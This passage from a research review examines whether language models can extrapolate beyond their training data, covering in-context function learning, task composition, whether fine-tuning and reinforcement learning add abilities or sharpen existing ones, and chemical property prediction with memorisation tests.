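| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 96.7% |

With the explanation, GPT-5 matched the score of a program that checks every possible three-state machine, which got 96.4%. The program can't get everything right because the examples sometimes allow more than one answer. GPT-5 could therefore find an unfamiliar function when told what kind to look for, but it had difficulty discovering the kind itself. The explanation helped less on a second task, completing strings so that they belonged to the language. GPT-5's score rose from 77.9% to 87.5%, still below the 4-gram model's 89.6%.

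Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a similar gap with hidden maps. They placed unrelated words on a line or grid and gave the models a long list of moves between neighboring words, from which the models had to work out the layout. Then they gave examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two squares below, and asked the models to apply it to another word.

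In open models such as Gemma 3, the internal activity for each word came to reflect its place on the map. Yet these models usually failed to apply the rule, reaching only about 40% accuracy even in the easier grid tests. Accuracy was usually much higher when the researchers stated every word's coordinates, and some models passed 75%. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because the models had encoded the map but couldn't make much use of it.

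GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models answered almost perfectly, though, when Lepori and colleagues told them the layout. As in Gupta and colleagues' main task, the models could work with a structure once they had been told what it was. This gives some support to Zahavy's distinction between finding a premise and reasoning from it, although a three-state machine and a grid are far simpler than a new theory of gravity. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the models of late 2026 still have this difficulty.

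### Building a new task from known steps

A model that can only select functions it learned in training may still be able to do a new task by selecting several of them in turn. Tong, Zeng and Zhang describe this mathematically in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026). In their theory, a model uses the examples in the prompt to identify a task it saw in training. A complete task that never occurred in training has a probability of zero, so the model can't select it. But if someone breaks the task into steps that did occur, the model can select each step separately.

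Adding two seven-digit numbers is an example. A model that can add only six-digit numbers could find 4,738,291 + 2,615,847 as follows:

- Add the numbers without their last digits: 473,829 + 261,584 = 735,413.
- Multiply the result by ten: 7,354,130.
- Add the last digits: 1 + 7 = 8.
- Combine the results: 7,354,130 + 8 = 7,354,138.

For a plan with K steps and N examples of each step, Tong, Zeng and Zhang limit the total error to

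the sum over all K steps of (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ).

For step k, αₖ measures how strongly each example distinguishes the intended step from its rivals, and βₖ covers difficulties that don't depend on the number of examples. More examples quickly shrink the part of the error governed by αₖ and βₖ, but they don't remove εₖ, which measures how far the real model departs from the ideal one. This error can add up over the steps, so long plans are again less reliable than short ones.

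The researchers tested the idea on Llama 3.2-3B after training it further on six-digit addition and the other steps of the plan. The model was more stable when it could already do every step. A plan that included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps did worse than asking for the answer directly. The researchers supplied the plan in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found either plan itself.

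Tong, Zeng and Zhang also show why the choice of examples matters. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean capitals or largest cities, while "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out capitals. In a test that paired countries with sports, Qwen3-235B scored 60% with examples that pointed clearly to one rule and 20% with ambiguous ones. So a model may fail on a new prompt because the examples fit more than one function, even if it has already learned the right one.

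In *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment that bears on both selection and composition. They trained a model on arithmetic problems of the form z = ax + by, where a and b change from task to task, and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. The model did not extrapolate, but it could solve tasks it had partly learned, and more varied training tasks helped. This fits the idea that a model can solve some new tasks by using familiar parts. But one small experiment isn't enough to conclude that the same limit applies to much larger models.

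### What carries over from small models to large ones

The benefit of varied training is the finding most likely to carry over to large language models, because it appears with numbers, symbols and artificial documents, and in several kinds of network. The threshold of 120 degrees does not carry over, because there is no agreed way to measure the angle between translating a sentence and finding a bug. Goddard and colleagues note that similarity is less clear outside their simple setting. It is also unclear what counts as a family of tasks in ordinary language. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat part of their experiment with tokens instead of plain numbers, the model hardly learned at all.

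Like the route-finding models, the small transformers had to answer directly, so their failures may be weak evidence about a model that can reason in steps. A reasoning model can guess that a set of points combines a line and a wave, check the guess against the examples and revise it. It can also write a program to do the fitting. GPT-5's jump after Gupta and colleagues explained the structure suggests that this kind of search can work well when the model has a description of what to search for.

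The training data of large models also covers general methods, such as least squares. A model that selects least squares can find a set of weights that nobody has written down, so the function is new even though the method is known. This may be enough for many practical purposes, such as predicting how a physical system will behave or correcting a chemical estimate from an example. The selection account implies a much tighter limit on problems that no existing method solves.

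## Whether further training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

A prompt can only use what a model's weights already allow it to do. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, so they might give a model new methods, or they might just make it use its existing methods more reliably. The answer determines whether developers can keep extending a model's abilities after pretraining or are limited to the methods it learned there.

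### Brittle reasoning in a world of two operations

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that these steps mostly imitate patterns in the training data and fail when a problem differs from those patterns.

One study trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main test, each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the final one. There are only four such combinations.

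The models got 100% right on combinations they had trained on. After training on three of the four combinations, they got 0.01% right on the fourth. They got nothing right when the test included an operation missing from training.

In the tests on a fourth combination, the intermediate string was always correct but the final one was almost always wrong. A model trained on replacing letters and then moving one, but never on replacing them twice, did the first replacement correctly and then moved a letter, as it had in training. In another test, a model trained on the two operations in one order was asked to do them in the other. It got every answer right because the order doesn't affect the result, but its steps were wrong every time.

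Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, because they added or dropped letters to return to four. Changing the question's format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols lowered accuracy too.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They found it again when they fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the same kind of data, which suggests that the results also apply to real language models.

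Lack of variety in the training data is a bigger problem than model size. Goddard and colleagues, and Li and Webb, found that networks learned general rules only when their training tasks were varied enough. A model that sees three combinations can easily store each one separately. Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly learned an unseen combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which suggests they already had most of what they needed.

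Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. It says that the expected error on test data is, with high probability, at most

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test and training distributions differ. The theorem guarantees good results on similar data, but it doesn't predict bad results on different data. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, and no model can do worse than B anyway.

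### Drawing conclusions from fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a fact that appears in none of its training examples. In 2024, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food.

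They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to combine evidence from many training documents instead of reading it in the prompt. In another task, they fine-tuned the model on the inputs and outputs of functions with random names. It could then write Python definitions of simple functions such as x + 14 and 3x + 2, and work out their inverses. But the results were unreliable. The model never learned some functions, and it did poorly when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

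A commenter on the researchers' summary suggested that GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, and of subtracting 176 from a number, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to the old concept. The model could then use everything it had learned about that concept in pretraining. Another commenter replied that the models were much better at predicting new examples of the training task than at stating the fact behind them, so learning to predict the examples doesn't automatically bring the ability to state the fact. Even so, the model needed no new concept, and the result is consistent with extrapolating only a short way beyond the training data.

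Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Some of it described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model had to choose the right name for a description from four options. It scored close to zero, where guessing would score 25%, because it always chose names that had come after a description in training. With the same sentences in the prompt, it got nearly everything right.

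The gap was smaller in a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Here fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts offered another way to the answer. Both methods had trouble with categories for which the data gave only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model read the training documents in its prompt and write down rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions. When they added this text to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with the documents in its prompt, and sometimes better. The model could already draw these conclusions when the facts were in its prompt, so it could help extend its own training data.

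Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite, that fine-tuning worked much better than in-context learning. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can reverse a sentence by finding one fact in the prompt, but has to combine many distances to identify Paris. Thousands of small changes to the weights may combine them better than reading the prompt once.

### Better single answers and pass@k

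Reinforcement learning makes a model's own successful attempts more likely. Critics conclude that it can only sharpen abilities the model already has.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. If training then raises the success rate to 80% per attempt, the model becomes far more useful, but it could solve the problem before that training.

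Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Suppose a model starts with a 1% success rate on each of two problems, and training raises one rate to 90% but lowers the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion weights, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models solved more problems on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the share of problems a 32-billion-weight model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after. In another experiment,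 the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

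On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. But they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, let a small model solve more problems no matter how many attempts it had.

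This is good evidence about the tests used, but those tests cover subjects that are common in pretraining data. If a model can already solve most of a test's problems within 256 attempts, few problems are left that could reveal a new ability.

### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models on one kind of mathematics problem and tested them on another. They used three kinds of novelty based on the work of Margaret Boden, who studied creativity:

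- Exploratory problems need a familiar method on a harder case. A model might practice counting rectangles inside a regular octagon, then have to count them inside a 12-sided polygon.
- Compositional problems combine skills that the model practiced separately. After finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, it might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
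- Transformative problems need a different approach. In training, a model might count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through the cases. The test asks for the number of words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases becomes hopeless as n grows, but there is a shortcut. Three letters form 3ⁿ strings of length n, and only the three strings that repeat a single letter use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

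Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most on exploratory problems. In a family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty used in training and to 83% on harder puzzles. Gains in other areas were smaller, and accuracy on the harder geometry problems rose by only 8 percentage points. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training covered every easier level.

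In the compositional tests, the model got better at the separate skills but usually gained less than 6 points on problems that combined them. On transformative problems, it often scored zero after training. Its one clear improvement there, of 10 points, was on variants easy enough to solve with the familiar method. In a test about matrices, accuracy on the transformative problems fell from 70% to 40%, perhaps because training had strengthened the method that these problems were designed to rule out.

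### Training on combinations

Sun and colleagues' model never practiced combining its skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether such practice makes a difference. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring characters, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the other order gives «a»«a»«b».

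Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function through fine-tuning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that used only some of the functions, rewarding only correct final answers. Finally, they tested it on combinations of the remaining functions.

When the model practiced only single functions, its accuracy stayed below 25% on problems that applied two functions in a row and near zero on three or more. Practice on pairs raised its accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to about 15% on four. The model had never practiced combinations that long, or any combination of the functions in the test.

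Practice in combining string functions also helped on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills but had practiced combining only string functions scored 35% on Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

Still, accuracy fell quickly with length. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time, about the best score for single functions, would get three in a row right 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Actual accuracy was about 30%, which suggests that long combinations caused additional errors, as long routes did for Tong and colleagues' models.

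Yuan and colleagues think the results in *OMEGA* were weak because the training lacked combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practice on those skills alone carries over less well to combined tasks.

But the string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, while Sun and colleagues deliberately left out problems that a model could solve by applying two skills one after the other. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) draws a similar distinction to explain why a model in its programming tests scored 60–70% on new combinations of skills. The model could solve these by joining parts of a simulation program, such as those for rotating and moving boxes, without inventing new reasoning steps. On problems with qualitatively new behavior,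 such as perfectly periodic paths, its score stayed near zero.

Countdown comes closer to choosing a combination, because the player has to decide how to group the numbers. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that skills learned through reinforcement learning on this game carried over to larger sets of numbers and to unfamiliar ways of grouping them. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and continued to have trouble with expressions nested mostly on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

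*Composition-RL* (2026) tested larger models on mathematics. It joined pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first, and trained models on these pairs with reinforcement learning. The table compares their performance on new chains of three problems with that of models trained on ordinary problems.

| Model size (weights) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
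|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

All four models improved on chains longer than those they had practiced, so the effect isn't limited to small models or invented string functions. But the problems again come in a fixed order, so the experiment shows that practice makes models better at carrying out a longer plan and gives little evidence about whether they can find one.

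### The edge of competence

Although practice on pairs can help with chains of three, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that training directly on the hardest problems doesn't work. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train each model on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

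On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as expected from the sharpening argument. But training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15–20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

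Difficulty matters so much because the training works by reinforcing successful attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the model will solve fewer than one problem in a thousand. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns very little, because there are no failures to compare the successes with.

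This finding reconciles much of the earlier evidence. Yue and colleagues tested models on subjects that pretraining had covered well, where further training could mostly sharpen existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues used unfamiliar problems that the model could occasionally solve. The finding also suggests that abilities could be extended in stages, since a model that has mastered problems with 14 operations may then be able to learn longer ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing new problems as the model improves, but their main experiments don't show how much it would gain from repeated rounds.

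Reinforcement learning still needs a starting point from pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers set arithmetic problems with the same structure in different kinds of story, such as ones about a zoo or a school. They made one kind of story rare in pretraining, where it appeared only in problems with two operations, and then used it for half of the reinforcement learning problems. The models failed to transfer their skills to that kind of story when it made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but at 1% they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

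Developers can also create a starting point for reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% because correct attempts were rare. Fine-tuning on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together had half the training budget of reinforcement learning alone.

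### Inventing a method or choosing a better one

All of these gains might come from using familiar methods for longer. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked directly for a new method. They used problems in modular arithmetic, where 7 + 6 gives 2 because numbers start again at zero after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary labels. Some problems required finding the result from a starting number, and others required finding the starting number from the result.

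In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model to reason forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. All three versions got about 80% right on problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forward-only models leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the models trained on both methods reached at least 95%.

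The models that could already use both methods learned which one suited each problem. The models that started with only one method improved on the problems it suited but never learned the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves strategies that a model already has. The training penalized models for moving far from their starting point, which may have discouraged new strategies, although the results held under several other settings.

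Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion. They pretrained a model to simplify strings of symbols one small step at a time, then trained it further by rewarding only correct final results. The model first became more reliable at the small steps. It then began combining several steps into one and carrying out independent steps at the same time. It reused these shortcuts on new problems and solved some that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

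They compared this with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes many solutions and trains only on the successful ones. Models trained that way improved quickly but leveled off, and they produced many invalid shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues also found that rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions barely helped with three. Reinforcement learning may have done better because it can make failed attempts less likely as well as reinforce successes.

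Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. The trained model could find valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before training. These shortcuts also worked for a type of problem that had never required them in training.

Such a change can be large. Suppose a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts on average. It has about a 10% chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts. To have an even chance within 16, its success rate would have to rise to about 4%, more than 400 times as high.

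If an ability means being able to do something in a realistic number of attempts, the model gained an ability. One could still call this sharpening, because the solution, like any text, had some probability from the start.

The two studies also looked for different kinds of new method. One looked for a shortcut made from familiar steps, which is close to what the model could already do. The other looked for a switch from forward to backward reasoning, which a model can't make just by merging steps. Together with the results on the transformative problems in *OMEGA*, this suggests that reinforcement learning can combine parts a model already has into new procedures, but has much more trouble finding a different approach.

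### How far learning from one problem carries

*The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how far fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt generalize. The researchers started with 64 programming problems and made or chose four variants of each, increasingly different from the original. The first asks for the same program in C++ instead of Python, the second presents the same underlying task in a new story, the third is a different problem that needs the same general technique, and the fourth is unrelated.

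Methods that memorize their training problems better may also do better on other problems. To control for this, the researchers compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Thinking at points in training where the two methods did about equally well on the original problems. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

| Method | Original problem | In C++ | New story | Same technique | Unrelated |
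|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Solved example in the prompt | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |

A solved example in the prompt helped the model a lot when the new problem was the same task presented differently. When the problem only shared a technique with the example, or was unrelated to it, the model did worse than with no example.

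Fine-tuning on reference solutions helped with the C++ versions but hardly at all beyond them. After this training, 17.6% of the model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model learned the surface form of the Python solutions as well as their logic. When the model trained on its own correct solutions instead, 6.8% of its programs failed to compile, and it kept more of its skill on distant problems.

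Reinforcement learning improved performance at every distance from the training problems. The gain was 13 percentage points on unrelated problems but only 9 on problems with a shared technique, so much of the gain on distant problems may come from better general programming habits rather than lessons from particular problems. The advantage on distant problems also disappeared when the researchers used 256 training problems or a different model, but the advantage on close variants remained.

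When the researchers added hints about the solution during reinforcement learning, the model reached the same level on the original problems after 60 or 70 training steps instead of 170. It did about as well on the close variants as it had without hints, but worse on problems that shared only a technique with the originals or nothing at all.

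## Predicting chemical properties outside the known range

Chemists often want to know about molecules that nobody has made yet, especially ones with more extreme properties than any known substance. They can check predictions by measurement or calculation. Chemistry is therefore a good test of whether the results from letter strings and linear functions carry over to practical questions.

A chemist can describe a molecule to a language model in SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), a notation that spells out the molecule atom by atom. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom. SMILES leaves out the hydrogen atoms here because they can be inferred from the rest. Parentheses mark side branches, and matching digits show where a ring closes. The model then predicts a property, such as how well the molecule dissolves in water. For a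 mixture, the prompt lists the ingredients instead.

Cha and Lee (2024), in *Evaluating Extrapolation Ability of Large Language Model in Chemical Domain*, asked a language model to predict the properties of epoxy polymers made with a raw material that appeared in none of its examples. The model tended to adjust its predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Adding a single example with the new material corrected the size of the adjustment.

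### Values beyond the training range

Much larger tests of specialized chemistry models have found the same split between direction and size. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested models on predicting ten computed properties of small organic molecules, including density, heat capacity and several electron energies. For each property, they estimated how common each value was and set aside the molecules with the rarest values, usually the highest and lowest. These molecules made up a tenth of the data for the eight properties taken from QM9, a collection of about 134,000 molecules. They also set aside a random sample of the other molecules as an ordinary test and trained the models on the rest.

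This design measures distance from the training data by the property value being predicted rather than by the input molecule. A held-out molecule may have an ordinary structure, but its correct value usually lies outside the training range.

A common score for such predictions is R², which is 1 when the predictions follow the true values perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. It is misleading when the test set consists of two extremes. Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3 at the low end and 101, 102 and 103 at the high end, and a model predicts 2, 1 and 2, then 102, 101 and 102. Its R² over all six molecules is above 0.999 because its predictions separate the low values from the high ones, even though they are unrelated to the true values within each end. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore calculate R² separately for each end and average the two results, which gives a "binned R²" of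 zero in this example.

Across more than 150 combinations of model and task, none of the 15 models tested did well on every property. GotenNet, which works from the distances between atoms, had the lowest error on seven of the ten properties. On average, its error was three times as large for the extreme molecules as for ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.2 for zero-point vibrational energy, the energy that a molecule's vibrations keep even at absolute zero, and 6.8 for the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's electric charge is distributed.

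The models that did badly often distinguished the extreme molecules from ordinary ones, but their predictions stayed close to the range of the training values. Even good models had trouble predicting magnitudes. GotenNet's binned R² for density was 0.947, so it ranked the extreme molecules very well, yet its error on them was five times its error on ordinary molecules.

Vibrational energy and heat capacity grow roughly in proportion to the number of atoms and bonds, so a model that has learned what each part contributes can add these amounts up for a molecule whose values lie outside the training range. No model did well on the dipole moment or on the energies of the outermost electrons, which depend on how electrons behave across the whole molecule. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models failed because their inputs contain no explicit information about electrons. These results fit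 the view that a model can extrapolate well beyond its data when it has learned a suitable rule, and they show that its success depends heavily on the property being predicted.

Nine of the 15 models represent a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds, often with their positions in space. Four are small transformers that take SMILES text as input. For three of these, Antoniuk and colleagues compared versions with and without pretraining on large collections of molecules. Pretraining reduced the average error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35% but left it almost unchanged on extreme ones. But the fourth, ModernBERT, reached a binned R² of 0.99 for vibrational energy, so text input doesn't rule out extrapolation.

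Adding some of the extreme molecules to the training data improved predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties. This extends the training range, as longer routes did in Tong and colleagues' experiments, but doesn't show that the model can predict beyond the new range.

None of these 15 models is a general-purpose language model. In an appendix, Antoniuk and colleagues also tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, without fine-tuning it. Its binned R² was about 0.1 at best, but it also did badly on ordinary molecules, and for heat capacity its error was smaller on the extreme ones. LLaMA had not trained on the benchmark's training set, so the benchmark's division between ordinary and extreme molecules did not reflect the limits of LLaMA's own training data. Antoniuk and colleagues warn that this data may contain some of the test values, and advise against comparing LLaMA directly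 with the other models. Their list of prompts also swaps the units of density and heat of formation, so LLaMA may have been given the wrong units. The test is therefore very weak evidence of how far language models can extrapolate.

### Unfamiliar structures

Researchers can also hold out kinds of structure instead of extreme values. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) left out one chemical element at a time, or a whole row or column of the periodic table. In other tests, they left out materials with a particular type of crystal structure.

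A test that leaves one element out of the training data may require little extrapolation, because the model may have trained on similar elements. Potassium, for example, sits between sodium and rubidium in the same column of the periodic table, and all three behave similarly. A model trained on sodium and rubidium compounds may be able to predict the properties of a potassium compound by interpolating between them, even if it has never seen potassium. Leaving out the whole column makes the test harder because it removes these similar elements.

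Researchers often hold out molecular scaffolds, the ring systems and links that form a molecule's core. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested a language model trained to translate between SMILES and a molecule's network of atoms. In its property tests, 55.3% of the scaffolds had not occurred in training, and errors on molecules with new scaffolds were only slightly higher than on the full test set. The full test set includes the molecules with new scaffolds, so the comparison understates the difference between familiar and new scaffolds, but accuracy did not collapse. A molecule with a new core can still have an ordinary property value, which the model may be able to predict from familiar parts.

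### Prediction or recall

A good prediction from a commercial model may come from memorization, because chemists have published the best-known datasets many times. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of memorization in the digits of the models' answers.

They tested nine models, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on three datasets from before 2018. The first gives the solubility of 1,128 compounds in water. The second gives the lipophilicity of 4,200 compounds, which is how readily they dissolve in an oily liquid rather than in water. The third gives the computed atomization energies of 6,834 molecules, which is the energy needed to break each molecule into separate atoms.

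Suppose the published value for a molecule is 3.27. A model that has memorized the value gets all three digits right, while one that estimates it from the structure may well get the 3 but then has only about a one in ten chance of getting the 2. The table shows how often the models got the next digit right with no examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Second digit right, if the first was | Third digit right, if the first two were |
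|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomization energy | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency (published in 2025) | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Boiling points from Wikipedia | 81.7% | 83.8% |

The models clearly remembered the boiling points, but their results on the three older datasets were close to chance, as were those on antiviral data published after their knowledge cutoff. (Results for atomization energies are slightly higher in the first column because some second digits are especially common in that dataset.) The models could still be useful without exact recall, since the median correlation between predicted and measured solubility was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

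The same group found much more recall in a later, larger test. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 12 datasets and found significant recall in 47 of the 264 combinations at the lowest reasoning settings, and in 89 when models were asked for about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Most cases came from five datasets, including the solubility data that had seemed clean. The two results are compatible because the earlier study asked for answers without reasoning, and because older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed less recall than newer ones in the later test.

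The clearest case of recall came from FreeSolv, a dataset of the energy change when a molecule moves from gas into water. Most of its entries carry a default experimental uncertainty of 0.6 kilocalories per mole, but one model had a median error of 0.02. A model cannot reliably predict random measurement error from a molecule's structure, so such close agreement suggests the model had memorized the published values.

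Removing the dataset files from the training data might not prevent this. Recall was strongest for datasets whose molecules appear in many documents, and had little to do with how many copies of the dataset file itself the researchers found in open text collections.

### What models learn from the examples

Memory and chemical knowledge can both help a model before it sees any examples. In an earlier study, Busch and colleagues measured what the examples add by giving the models 60 or 1,000 molecules with their values and then hiding more and more of the context.

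The most informative prompts named the property, while others called it only a "molecular property". The least informative ones called it a "sample property" and replaced every character in the SMILES strings with another, so that CCO might become QQZ. This keeps the pattern of the string but hides which atoms it contains. The researchers used each type of prompt with both the original values and reversed, rescaled values, for six versions in all.

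With 1,000 examples, hiding all the context lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation from 0.96 to 0.92 on solubility, but from 0.72 to 0.35 on lipophilicity. The model could predict solubility almost as well from the examples alone, but it relied much more on what it already knew to predict lipophilicity. The models did not learn anything very sophisticated from the disguised strings, since none clearly beat a simple regression that only counted how often each character occurred in a molecule's string.

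Prior knowledge could also make predictions worse. In 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, the models did worse with 60 examples than with none, although they usually did better with 1,000 than with 60. On atomization energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of only about 0.06 when the prompt gave the full context, but 0.44 when it hid everything. The model's prior knowledge of the property may have been wrong, or the model may have had trouble with the large negative numbers in the original data. In either case, its low score with full context underestimates what it could learn from the examples.

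*Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (Joe, Song and Chang, 2026) found that seven language models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly, but became less accurate when the weights were transformed with nonlinear functions. Conventional machine-learning methods did better on the transformed weights. The original weight is just the sum of the atoms' weights, but predicting the transformed weight also requires inferring a function from the examples. The result fits the view that models are better at selecting a method learned in training than at learning a new one from the prompt.

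Newer models make much better use of a few examples. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They chose three datasets for which their digit test found no recall, and used only test molecules they could not find in seven open collections of training text. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than each of the eight conventional methods on all three datasets.

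Its largest lead was on lipophilicity, with a typical error of 0.60, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN, a strong conventional method. These values are on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten, so the predictions were typically off by factors of about 4 and 15, respectively.

With 1,000 examples, the conventional methods came much closer to the language models. TabPFN's lipophilicity error fell by almost half between 30 and 1,000 examples, while the language models' errors fell by 18% to 37%. This suggests that the language models started with useful knowledge about lipophilicity, even though they apparently hadn't memorized the values in this dataset. They could do more than recall values, because they could apply this knowledge to molecules that were probably new to them.

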